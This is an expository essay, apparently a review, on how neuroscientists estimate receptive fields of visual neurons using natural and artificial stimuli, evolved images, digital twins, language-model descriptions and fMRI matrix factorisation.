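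In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Take two pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a neuron that responds only to the first, so that $w = (1, 0)$. Then

$$Cw = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second pixel has no effect on the neuron, but it looks almost as important as the first because it is usually bright when the first is.

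Multiplying the average by the inverse of $C$ removes this error and gives back $(1, 0)$. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, used this correction on recordings from monkeys, but it is hard to apply in practice because it amplifies noise. At a correlation of 0.99, the sum of the two pixels has a variance of 3.98 and their difference only 0.02, so the correction amplifies the difference, including its noise, 199 times as much as the sum. David and Gallant therefore used an approximate inverse that ignores combinations of pixels that vary too little in the films, which loses any part of the receptive field that depends on those combinations.

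Even with unlimited data, the correction is not guaranteed to work if the stimuli are not Gaussian. Three equally common images are enough to show why:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −1 | 1 | Silent |
| Image B | 0 | −2 | Silent |
| Image C | 1 | 1 | Fires |

The neuron fires whenever pixel 1 is brighter than 0.5 and ignores pixel 2. Only image C makes it fire, so the spike-triggered average is $(1, 1)$. Dividing by the pixel variances, 2/3 and 2, gives $(1.5, 0.5)$. The irrelevant pixel still gets a third of the weight of the relevant one, even though the two pixels have no correlation to correct for.

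In this example, pixel 2 is bright whenever pixel 1 is far from zero in either direction, a relationship that correlation does not measure. Photographs contain many such relationships because they contain edges and objects. The error comes from combining a nonlinear neuron with non-Gaussian stimuli. If the neuron's response were proportional to pixel 1, with no threshold, the correction would give the right answer for these three images.

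The spike-triggered average fails for some neurons even when the stimuli are ideal. A neuron that responds to $x^2$, as a complex cell roughly does, is excited equally by a bright line and a dark line. The bright and dark stimuli that precede its spikes therefore cancel on average, giving zero, as if the neuron had no receptive field. Researchers can instead measure the variance of the stimuli before spikes. For a Gaussian stimulus with a variance of 1, the variance before this neuron's spikes is 3, which shows that $x$ affects its firing.

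Natural stimuli can make the same neuron look like something it isn't. Intensities in nature are often lopsided, with many values slightly below the mean and a few far above it. Suppose that $x$ is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, so that its mean is still zero. The neuron that responds to $x^2$ fires four times as much for the rarer, brighter value, and its spike-triggered average is

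$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}(1)(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(4)(2)}{\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(4)} = 1$$

Without correcting for the asymmetric intensity of natural stimuli, a researcher would conclude that a neuron prefers bright to dark when it responds equally to both. In *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity*, Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) noted that several methods corrected for correlations but none for this asymmetry, and developed one that did.

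Rust and Movshon were right that natural stimuli can make it hard to tell a neuron's properties from those of the images, and that all of these methods rely on assumptions, even with artificial stimuli. But researchers can address these problems by improving their calculations, whereas no analysis can make up for stimuli they never presented.

### Testing the same neurons with both

In 2004, David, Vinje and Gallant compared the two approaches directly. They showed awake macaques films that imitated what reaches a V1 receptive field as the eyes move around a natural scene, and rapid sequences of gratings. They fitted the same kind of model to each set of responses and used both fitted models to predict responses to a new natural film. The model fitted to natural films was on average more than twice as accurate, and it predicted responses better for more than three quarters of the neurons.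 The estimated receptive fields also differed, mostly in which stimuli suppressed the neuron and when.

This is good evidence for using natural stimuli to predict responses to natural stimuli, but weaker evidence that they reveal how the neuron works. Any model that is too simple will fit differently depending on the stimuli. For example, if a neuron's response is the square of the contrast, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1 for contrasts between 0 and 1, and a slope of 4 for contrasts between 1 and 3. Each line predicts responses in its own range better than the other line does, but both have the wrong shape. The difference in slope shows that a straight line is inadequate, but it doesn't show that either range better reveals how the neuron works.

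In 2005, David and Gallant compared two models of how neurons responded to the same films, which helps to separate the effect of the stimuli from the effect of the model. They recorded from 72 V1 neurons in two macaques and set aside about 10% of the data for testing. One model applied a linear filter to the image. The other first measured how much of each stripe width and orientation the image contained, ignoring where the stripes were, and then applied a filter to those amounts, which let it describe complex cells.

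For one neuron, which behaved like a complex cell, the linear model explained 3% of the variance and the alternative 37%. For another, which behaved like a simple cell, the linear model did better, with 29% against 14%. The averages were:

| | Linear model | Model that ignores position |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 13% | 19% |
| After correcting for noise | 21% | 40% |

The correction matters a lot because neurons respond a little differently each time the same film plays, and no model based on the film can predict those differences. David and Gallant estimated how well each model would do with unlimited recordings. They could do this for only the 49 neurons with the most data, and the estimate involves some extrapolation, so the 40% is less certain than the 19%.

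Hubel and Wiesel had used bars and spots to discover a property of complex cells, and adding that property to the model nearly doubled the corrected score. This fits Rust and Movshon's explanation that researchers had been using models that lacked known mechanisms to test responses to natural stimuli. But the better model still failed to account for 60% of the explainable variance. David and Gallant listed several known effects that might account for some of it, including adjustments to contrast and suppression from the surroundings, but did not show that these would be enough.

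Two experiments led by Tatyana Sharpee addressed the problem of calculation with a method that accounts for the neuron's nonlinearity. It searches for the filter whose output carries the most information about when the neuron spikes, and it needs neither Gaussian stimuli nor the inverse of $C$. In *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* (2006), she and her colleagues used it to compare cat V1 neurons' responses to natural scenes and to noise with the same brightness and contrast. The filters for the two kinds of stimuli still differed. During natural scenes, which contain relatively little fine detail, the neurons became more sensitive to the scarce levels of detail over a period of 40 seconds to many minutes.

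If that is right, part of a neuron's receptive field really depends on what the animal has been looking at, and no single experiment with noise or gratings can give a final measurement of it. This dependence is also arguably an addition to the standard model that researchers found with the help of natural stimuli, a year after Rust and Movshon wrote that there were no such additions. They could reply that artificial noise without fine detail would presumably produce the same change. That seems fair, although experimenters would first have needed a reason to try such noise.

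In 2008, Sharpee, Miller and Stryker compared two methods of calculating filters for cat simple cells. With noise, the usual corrected average and Sharpee's method gave similar filters, as expected mathematically for Gaussian stimuli. With natural stimuli, the two could give very different ones. Sharpee's filters predicted responses better and changed less between noise and natural stimuli, although some difference remained. David, Vinje and Gallant had used the corrected average, so they may have overestimated how much natural films change a receptive field. Their comparison of predictions is more reliable, because they tested it on responses not used to fit either version of the model.

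Natural scenes can also reveal parts of a receptive field that noise barely stimulates. In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex* (2020), Almasi, Meffin and colleagues compared the responses of cat neurons to natural scenes and to noise of the same overall contrast, using a model that can find several filters for each neuron. They found around twice as many filters with natural scenes. Higher firing rates did not explain the difference. The features that the filters respond to reached much higher contrasts in natural scenes than in noise, where a clear edge or line almost never appears by chance.

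### Combining natural and artificial stimuli

Some researchers now make artificial images that keep selected properties of natural ones. They run a photograph of a texture, such as bark or gravel, through a simulated population of V1 cells and measure how strongly the cells respond and how their responses vary together. Then they adjust an image of random noise until it produces the same measurements. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024) describes how this gives a "naturalistic" image that often looks much like the original texture. Experimenters can make as many samples of the same texture as they need by starting from different noise.

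For comparison, the researchers make a second image with the same amount of each stripe width and orientation but without the relationships between them. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (2018) explains that V1 neurons respond equally to both kinds of image on average, while neurons in V2, the next visual area, respond more strongly to the naturalistic ones. Comparing photographs with gratings might also have shown that V2 neurons respond more strongly to photographs, but it could not have shown why. Here, the amount of each orientation and stripe width can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both images.

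Movshon co-authored both texture studies, which are close to what he and Rust recommended in 2005. They wrote that it would be foolish to ignore the structure of natural images when designing artificial ones. But with this method the researcher must still decide which properties to copy, and a neuron that responds to something the simulated V1 cells don't measure may show no preference.

*Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* (2024) trained a network on recorded animal calls and used it to generate new ones for studying hearing. The generated calls evoked responses comparable to those evoked by real calls, and receptive fields estimated from either predicted responses equally well. Earlier artificial sounds had done worse than natural calls. Experimenters can vary generated calls systematically, which is difficult with recordings, but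 it may be less clear what each change means than it is when they rotate a grating by ten degrees.

Researchers now choose between natural and artificial stimuli mainly according to their purpose. Those who want to map orientation tuning still use gratings, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2024. Those who want to predict responses to varied images often train digital twins, which are models of recorded neurons, on thousands of natural images. Even in the retina, where the old linear-nonlinear model works best, one set of measurements doesn't serve every purpose. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) fitted two models to each cell, one to its responses to white noise and one to its responses to natural films, and found that models trained for a specific kind of stimulus predicted better.

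Rust and Movshon proposed building models with artificial stimuli and testing them with natural images. Training on natural images reverses that order, and artificial images can then be used to test the model. Rust and Movshon had worried about whether natural images could produce a trustworthy model, and *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2019), a study of human vision, gives one reason to share that worry. It discusses large databases in which many people have rated how visible various distortions are in photographs. Such databases are good for testing models, but some basic phenomena may hardly appear in them, and a model fitted to the ratings will then fail to reproduce those phenomena.

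The researchers demonstrated this with a standard model of the visual cortex that they had fitted to one of these databases. The model predicted the ratings well but got cross-masking wrong, in which one simple pattern makes another harder to see. With a few artificial patterns, the researchers could find the error and work out how to correct it. The corrected model still predicted the ratings competitively, so they could not have detected the error from the original model's good score on the photographs.

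## Searching for the stimuli that drive a neuron most

Vision researchers usually choose all their stimuli, whether gratings or photographs, before recording any responses. They can also use each response to help choose what to show the animal next, as Hubel and Wiesel did when they followed up the response to the edge of their glass slide, and as Gross, Bender and Rocha-Miranda did with paper cutouts. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, wrote that researchers had traditionally found effective stimuli through intuition, earlier findings and luck.

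An algorithm can search more systematically. Charles Connor, who had mapped V4 with Pasupathy, pioneered this with colleagues in V4 and IT, using algorithms that modified shapes according to a neuron's responses. In one study, the shapes varied in three-dimensional curvature and orientation. In 2019, several groups replaced such shapes with pictures generated by artificial networks. These pictures can contain almost anything.

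### Evolving an image

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a generator, an artificial network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. An algorithm can alter the picture by altering the code. The generator had learned from more than a million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. Its pictures share many statistical properties with photographs, though most don't look like them.

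Each experiment started with 40 pictures of random grey texture. A macaque looked at a small mark while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second over the receptive field of an IT neuron. A picture's score was the neuron's spike count between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, minus the background. The algorithm kept the ten best codes and made 30 new ones by recombining high-scoring codes and randomly changing some of their numbers. The monkey then saw the next 40 pictures, and the cycle continued for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours. The monkey could therefore see up to

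$$40 + 249 \times 30 = 7{,}510$$

different pictures. That is fewer than the 9,500 patterns Tang and colleagues drew, but most of these pictures were variations on ones that had already worked.

For one neuron near the back of IT, the search produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with several dark spots. The team repeated the experiment with the same neuron on other days, starting each time from random textures, and got similar pictures. Two days after the first experiment, they recorded its responses to 2,550 natural images and the best picture from each generation. Five of the ten most effective natural images showed a monkey's head and torso, and pictures from late generations produced stronger responses than those from early ones. The retest matters because a picture can rank highest in one round by chance when responses are noisy.

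The team ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys, recording from single neurons or small groups. Responses to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of them. Responses to a fixed set of reference images, shown throughout, stayed level or fell slightly, so the rise wasn't just a general increase in the neurons' activity. In 24 experiments, the best evolved picture drew a significantly stronger response than the best natural image from a sizeable collection of photographs. In one it drew a significantly weaker response, and in the other 21 there was no significant difference.

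At one site, photographs of a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown drove responses about 4% stronger than the evolved pictures did. The evolved pictures looked a little like this person, whom the monkeys saw every day. A researcher choosing stimuli to test a theory of vision would probably not include photographs of this person.

Earlier studies had described neurons in the back of IT as selective for fairly simple things, such as radial gratings, colours or a single eye. Many of the evolved pictures instead combined several features and colours into something like a whole object, although often not an identifiable one. Some results fit the older descriptions. The pictures evolved for one site repeatedly contained a black dot on a tan background, just left of where the monkey was looking, much as one would expect from a neuron that responds to a single eye.

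If an evolved picture captures what a neuron responds to, photographs similar to it should excite the neuron more than dissimilar ones. Ponce and colleagues measured similarity with an image-recognition network and chose ten photographs close to each evolved picture, ten at an intermediate distance and ten far away. The close photographs produced stronger responses than the other two groups, but weaker responses than the evolved pictures.

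The search also qualified a standard result about IT, that neurons there rank images in the same order even when the images move, turn or change size. When the team tested this with three natural and three evolved images, the order was more stable for the natural ones. A neuron's tolerance to such changes may therefore depend on how effective the test images are, and researchers who used weaker images may have overestimated it.

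As a check, they ran six experiments in V1, where they could compare the evolved pictures with ordinary orientation tuning. The search started from textures rather than gratings. Even so, the orientations in the part of the picture inside the receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with the tuning measured from gratings, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. The correlation was significant in five of the six experiments.

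### Optimising an image in a digital twin

Evolving images requires the animal to keep looking at the screen while the algorithm tries thousands of pictures, usually for one neuron or site at a time. Researchers can instead train a model of the neurons, called a digital twin, on recorded responses and run the search in the model. Walker, Sinz and colleagues did this in 2019 for V1 neurons in five mice, then showed the resulting images to the same animals.

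On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 natural images once and another 100 ten times, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, the team trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, using three shared layers and a separate output for each neuron. The network also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached about 78% of the best performance possible given the noise in the recordings.

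A model has another advantage, which is that a computer can calculate how its output would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. If $f(x)$ is the predicted response to an image $x$, the search repeatedly applies

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step brightens pixels that would increase the response and darkens those that would reduce it. To measure the same slopes on a living neuron, an experimenter would have to change every pixel separately. For a picture of only 1,000 pixels, that means 1,001 presentations for one step, or many more to average out the noise. The team also applied some constraints to keep the images smooth, and started from random pixels.

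They did this for 150 neurons in each mouse, choosing neurons that responded reliably and that the models predicted reasonably well. Many of the optimised images had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, unlike the Gabor that the standard account gives as the best stimulus for a V1 neuron. A Gabor is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges.

Over the following days, the mice saw these images along with several others for comparison, including one from a linear model of each neuron. For one mouse, the team also used the digital twin to find the best Gabor and the best of 5,000 new natural images. They showed the natural images both in full and cropped to the size of the optimised image.

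| Competitor | Neurons responding more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Best natural image, in full | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The result for Gabors is the strongest, because the computer searched finely through their possible sizes, positions and orientations for each neuron. The advantage over natural images is less clear, because a larger collection might have contained better ones. The best cropped photographs often looked very much like the optimised images. This suggests that corners and checkerboards are not artifacts of the model, and that a researcher with enough photographs could have found them too.

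Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo applied a similar method to V4 in monkeys, in a paper published online the same day as the evolution study. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a 2024 study that reused their recordings, describes the set-up. Three macaques saw 640 grey pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, each placed at random on an unrelated background. For each recording site, the researchers built a model that predicted the site's activity from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then synthesised patterns that the model predicted would make the site highly active, a goal they called "stretch", and showed them to the monkeys.

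MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that these patterns could produce very high activity in individual neurons. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the researchers argued that the model was already useful for controlling neurons, whether or not anyone understood how it worked. That is a fair claim about control, but a pattern that drives a V4 neuron does not yet explain what the neuron does. Ponce and colleagues also reported that their evolved pictures drove neurons more strongly than images optimised in network models of those neurons, so searching in a model may not find the best stimulus for the real cell.

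### What makes a neuron fire least

In most searches, researchers look for the stimulus that evokes a neuron's strongest response. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, also looked for the stimulus that evokes the weakest. Searching for the weakest response is informative only if the neuron fires at a reasonable rate without a stimulus, because a silent neuron cannot fire less. Many of the macaque V1 and V4 neurons they recorded had such a baseline.

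The monkeys saw between 7,500 and 15,000 natural images in each session. The team trained digital twins on the responses and used them to search for the images that would drive each neuron most and least. They optimised images from noise to raise or lower the predicted response, and they also ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins. They gave all the images equal contrast within the receptive field, so that an image could not rank lowest just because it was faint.

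The least effective images were as orderly as the most effective ones. In V1, many contained edges or textures that differed from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width or position. In V4, the preferred images included curved contours, textured surfaces, eye-like shapes and branching patterns, while the suppressive images had different but equally consistent combinations of contour, colour and texture.

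The standard models could explain some of this. A model simple cell is suppressed most by its preferred stripes shifted sideways, so that light falls where the cell responds to dark. When the team simulated simple and complex cells, the simple cells produced these shifted stripes, and the complex cells produced no consistent suppressive pattern. Neither model explains why real neurons had consistent suppressive images that differed from their preferred images in ways other than a sideways shift.

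The recordings partly confirm these predictions. Among test images that a monkey had seen, those the twin ranked lowest pushed the less selective neurons below their baseline. But nobody showed the monkeys the synthesised suppressive images. A second set of models also predicted that these images would suppress the neurons, so the prediction is less likely to be an artefact of one model. For V4, the second set had a different architecture, but it was trained on the same recordings and could share errors caused by gaps in them.

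A tuning curve measured with a few gratings might show the suppression as a low response at some angles, but it wouldn't show that a particular texture causes it. Franke and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it, so a researcher can't infer the image that suppresses a neuron most from the one that excites it most.

### From images to descriptions

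Someone still has to say what the pictures found by a search have in common. In May 2026, Lad and colleagues used a language model for this, with the same digital twins for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons.

They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and picked the 15 with the strongest predicted response for each neuron. For neurons with a suitable baseline, they also picked the 15 with the weakest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote a detailed paragraph about each picture, then read the paragraphs for one neuron and summarised what the pictures shared, for instance a glossy, dark sphere with a bright highlight. The team had it compare texts rather than pictures because such models are poor at finding a visual feature shared by many pictures at once.

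To test a summary, the team had the language model turn it into 15 prompts for new pictures, varying whatever was irrelevant according to the summary, and an image generator drew the pictures. The team rotated, shifted and slightly resized each picture, kept the version with the strongest predicted response, and checked where that response ranked among those to the 1.2 million photographs. When testing suppression, they kept the version with the weakest predicted response.

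The score for a neuron is that of its best new picture. Random photographs, which the team rotated and resized in the same way, did far worse. But if one takes the best of 15 attempts, even random photographs have a good chance of including one in the top 5%:

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

For the top 1% the chance is 14%. The reported scores for random photographs are much lower than this, so they apparently did not get the same number of attempts. It is therefore worth comparing the new pictures with both:

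| Neurons whose best new picture ranked in the | New pictures | Random photographs | Chance with 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4: top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% | 54% |
| V4: top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% | 14% |
| V4: bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 54% |
| V4: bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 14% |
| V1: top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% | 54% |
| V1: top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% | 14% |
| V1: bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% | 54% |
| V1: bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 14% |

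The descriptions of V4 neurons still look very good. For V1 suppression, the headline figure of 56.6% is hardly better than 15 random attempts would achieve, but the figure for the bottom 1% is clearly better than chance. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different images may suppress a V1 neuron, so one description doesn't cover them, or that words and image generators are too imprecise to convey exact angles and stripe widths.

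All these percentages are based on the digital twins' predictions. Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to a monkey, though they call doing so an essential next step. They also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well. In V4, that was 205 of 394 recorded neurons, so the 96.1% comes to about 197 neurons, or half of those recorded. The excluded neurons may be just as easy to describe, or they may be hard to predict because they respond to something the twins don't capture.

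The descriptions for V1 mostly mentioned oriented edges, stripe width and whether a feature was light or dark. No one had selected gratings or told the system what V1 neurons are supposed to do. Lad and colleagues treat this as a test with a known answer. The result is also good evidence that orientation tuning doesn't depend on Hubel and Wiesel's choice of stimuli.

The team partly guided this discovery, though, by instructing the language model to describe the size, placement and orientation of the features in the pictures. They also tried each new picture at every angle, because the image generator could not reliably draw edges at a neuron's preferred orientation. A vague description such as "a sharp straight edge" could therefore pass the test without giving the correct angle. The most persuasive evidence came before the language model described any images, when Franke and colleagues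 found that the V1 images from these twins consistently contained oriented edges and gratings.

Those images look more traditional than the corners and checkerboards from mouse V1, and than the complex patterns that Tang and colleagues found in macaques. The mouse results come from a different species and Tang's from different stimuli, but the models may also contribute to the differences. Franke's twin for V1 used only the first layer of a pretrained network, which may represent an edge more easily than a corner. Repeating the search with a deeper model of the same neurons could test this.

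Lad and colleagues report that they found no new kind of tuning in either area. The V4 descriptions combine curvature, texture and colour, all familiar from earlier work. But the same procedure produced all the descriptions, and researchers could apply it to areas where nobody yet knows which stimuli to try.

### What the generator can draw

A search can find only pictures that its generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much this matters by evolving pictures for the same recording site with two generators at once. DeePSim, which Ponce used in 2019, tends to make patchworks of texture and colour, while BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects. They interleaved pictures from both generators, so the monkey's attention and the quality of the recording affected both sets equally.

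They counted an experiment as successful if the response increased significantly:

| Area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Back of IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher using only BigGAN would have found no V1 site that met this standard, and might have attributed the failure to the neurons. In IT, both generators worked about equally well, but the pictures they produced could be very different. At one site, DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird-like creature on grass, and the responses to the two were about equally strong. Someone who saw only the BigGAN picture could easily have called the site a bird detector.

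Wang and Ponce think the site responded to a curved edge that appears in both the bird's neck and the brown surface. They argue more generally that IT neurons respond to local features that can occur in very different objects. To test this, they estimated which parts of the pictures mattered to each site and compared the resulting maps between the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. This difference supports their interpretation, but 0.13 is low, and some sites may respond to two unrelated things.

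DeePSim is the more flexible generator. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) points out that it can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in a vast number of ways, including many that resemble no object. But BigGAN's first pictures produced stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, and in IT its successful searches were also faster. When recording time is limited, a generator that starts closer to what a neuron responds to may find a better picture, even if it can produce fewer pictures overall.

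### What the twin has learned

Searching in a digital twin raises a different difficulty. The twin is most reliable for images like those in its training set, but optimisation moves away from them. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* treats the synthetic patterns from the V4 experiment as outside the range of the 640 natural-looking pictures. If the model greatly overestimates the response to a strange pattern, the search will tend to find that pattern because its predicted response is the highest.

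The best way to check a model's predictions for optimised images is to show the images to the animal. When Walker and Sinz did this, the predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.68. This is good, but individual images could still produce weaker responses than predicted.

Another concern about Lad's descriptions is the overlap in the models' training data. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin relied on a network trained on ImageNet, and the models that wrote the descriptions and drew the new pictures had probably learned from similar photographs. A feature that is common in such photographs is easier for all these models to detect, describe or draw, so their outputs can be consistent even when the description of the neuron is wrong. Random ImageNet photographs scored far lower on the same twin, so resemblance to ImageNet alone does not explain the new pictures'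 higher scores. This comparison cannot show whether a description would still work for paintings, scientific images or other images that ImageNet hardly contains.

### Responses between the extremes

Lad's descriptions come from only 30 of 1.2 million photographs, or one in 40,000: the 15 that drive a neuron most and the 15 that drive it least. Two neurons could share all 30 and still respond differently to other images. Suppose $x$ measures how closely an image resembles the one both neurons prefer, from 0 to 1, and that one neuron's response is $x$ and the other's is $x^4$. They have the same best and worst images, but for an image halfway between, the first responds at 50% of its maximum and the second at about 6%.

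Even the test of the new pictures is fairly loose. The top 5% contains 60,000 photographs, so a picture can pass while producing a much weaker response than the 15 photographs that the description came from.

Franke and colleagues estimated how well similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least effective images explains its responses to other images. They placed 200,000 photographs on a plane according to how similar each was to those two images. For the less selective neurons, position on the plane explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses, compared with 4% when two random images were used instead. Most of the variance remained unexplained, perhaps partly because the measure of similarity came from a model of human judgements.

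The measured shape of a tuning curve also depends on how close the search gets to a peak. A neuron whose response is $e^{-x^2/2}$ responds at 61%, 100% and 61% of its maximum when $x = -1$, 0 and 1, which looks like a hump. At $x = 1$, 2 and 3 it responds at 61%, 14% and 1%, which looks like a slope. Wang and Ponce saw this difference in real neurons when they varied BigGAN's pictures in small steps around the image where a search ended. After searches that had raised the response strongly, 52% of the significant tuning curves were humps and 12% were slopes. After weaker searches, 25% were humps and 36% were slopes. Researchers who have reported slopes in face-selective neurons and humps elsewhere may therefore have sampled different parts of similar curves.

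Many different stimuli may also drive a neuron equally well. When Walker and Sinz restarted their optimisation from different random images, they got nearly the same result each time. They took this as a sign that the mouse V1 neurons they had selected had few obvious invariances, which are changes to an image that leave the response the same. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the same kind of twin to look for images that differed from one another but all drove the neuron strongly. The researchers found such images and confirmed them in the mice. Restarting the search for one best image had not revealed them because that search did not favour variety.

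Researchers could also use a digital twin to study intermediate responses, but they would have to decide which of the million or so photographs between the extremes to examine. They could also use an algorithm to look for patterns in the responses to all the images at once, as some researchers have done with brain scans.

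## Finding categories in responses to thousands of natural images

Brain-imaging researchers often name parts of the visual cortex after the images that seem to drive them most. The fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other things, the parahippocampal place area more to scenes, and the extrastriate body area more to bodies. Researchers had each of these categories in mind before testing it, so the labels may partly reflect which categories they tried. One way to check is to show people thousands of varied photographs and let an algorithm sort the responses without being given any category labels.

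### What a localiser can show

Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking the changes in blood oxygen that follow it in small cubes of tissue called voxels. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If only a small group of them responds to one kind of image, the activity of the others can hide that response.

To find the face area, researchers use a test called a localiser. They show a person in the scanner faces and objects, and look for voxels that respond reliably more to the faces. The area's exact location varies from person to person, so this is a sensible way to find corresponding regions in different people. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, call the results robust and say much of their own research has relied on them, but they argue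 that a contrast between two conditions can't show that a region treats faces as a category.

Suppose a region responds at 8 to faces and 2 to chairs. It might also respond at 2 to everything else, which would justify calling it a face region. Or it might respond at 7 to cats, 6 to hands, 5 to dolls and so on down to chairs, with no gap. The localiser gives a difference of 6 in both cases.

Ritchie and colleagues illustrated this with brain scans of three people viewing photographs of 720 kinds of thing. In a face-selective region, nine kinds of face produced a much stronger average response than nine kinds of object, as expected. But when the team ranked all 720 kinds by response, the responses declined smoothly, and the top ten included animals and body parts as well as faces.

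The smooth decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Only nine of the 720 (1.25%) are kinds of face, so even a clearly separate group of that size would barely show up as a second hump. Photographs of animals also tend to include their faces. The body parts are harder to explain, unless the voxels contain a mix of neurons, some responding to faces and others to bodies.

### Separating the populations in a voxel

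Researchers can separate such mixtures if different voxels contain them in different proportions. Take three voxels that each contain some neurons that respond to faces and some that respond to food:

| | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two response profiles account for all nine numbers. The first is 10 for the face, 0 for the pizza and 1 for the chair, and the second is 0, 10 and 1. Voxel A is 90% the first profile, and voxel C is 90% the second. Voxel B is half of each, which is why it seems, on its own, to have no preference between faces and food.

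Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, did this on a large scale with a version of non-negative matrix factorisation, the method Jonas and Kording had applied to the chip. They arranged the responses in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel. The factorisation gave a set of components, each with a response to each picture and a weight in each voxel. Khosla and colleagues took each component to be a distinct population of neurons. The algorithm had no information about what the pictures showed or where in the brain the voxels were.

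A table can have more than one such solution. The nine numbers above also fit if the two profiles are those of voxels A and C (9, 1, 1 and 1, 9, 1) and B is an even mixture of them. We can't tell from the recordings alone whether the underlying populations are more selective than the most selective voxels, so the result depends partly on the algorithm's assumptions.

Khosla and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* explains that, for this dataset, eight adults looked at thousands of colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions and reported whether they had seen each one before. The voxels were 1.8 millimetres across. Khosla's team analysed responses to 5,445 to 10,000 pictures per person in roughly 6,500 to 9,600 voxels of the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and includes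 the face area.

They factorised each person's data separately and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of components, which came to about 20. Then they compared components between people, using pictures that everyone in the group had seen. Five components were consistent, with a median correlation above 0.5. The team had developed the analysis on four participants and publicly registered its hypotheses before analysing the other four. The top five components in the second group closely matched those in the first.

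The researchers named the components only at this stage, by looking at the 25 pictures that drove each one most in each person. Four of the components were familiar, with top pictures showing scenes, faces, text and bodies, respectively. Other people rated how prominent each category was in the pictures, and their ratings correlated strongly with the components' responses.

This is good evidence that earlier researchers had not simply imposed these categories on the brain through their choice of stimuli, but it doesn't show that they had found everything. The first group's five components accounted for about half of the repeatable variation in the second group's reliable voxels, which made up only 46% of the voxels in the pathway. The remaining component, the third most consistent of the five, responded most to pictures of food.

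### Food, colour and shape

Researchers had already tested the idea of a selective response to food. In 1999, Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher compared pictures of food textures with pictures of similar-looking textures of other things, found no stronger response to the food, and rejected the idea.

Khosla and colleagues think earlier studies missed the food selectivity because food-selective neurons share voxels with other populations. Pictures' rated food content had a correlation of 0.53 with the component's response, but only 0.41 with the average response of the 1% of voxels where the component was strongest. Faces showed no such difference. The gap could partly come from the algorithm's assumptions, but an earlier decomposition of responses in auditory cortex found a music component that was hard to see in individual voxels, and recordings from electrodes in people's brains later confirmed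 that selectivity.

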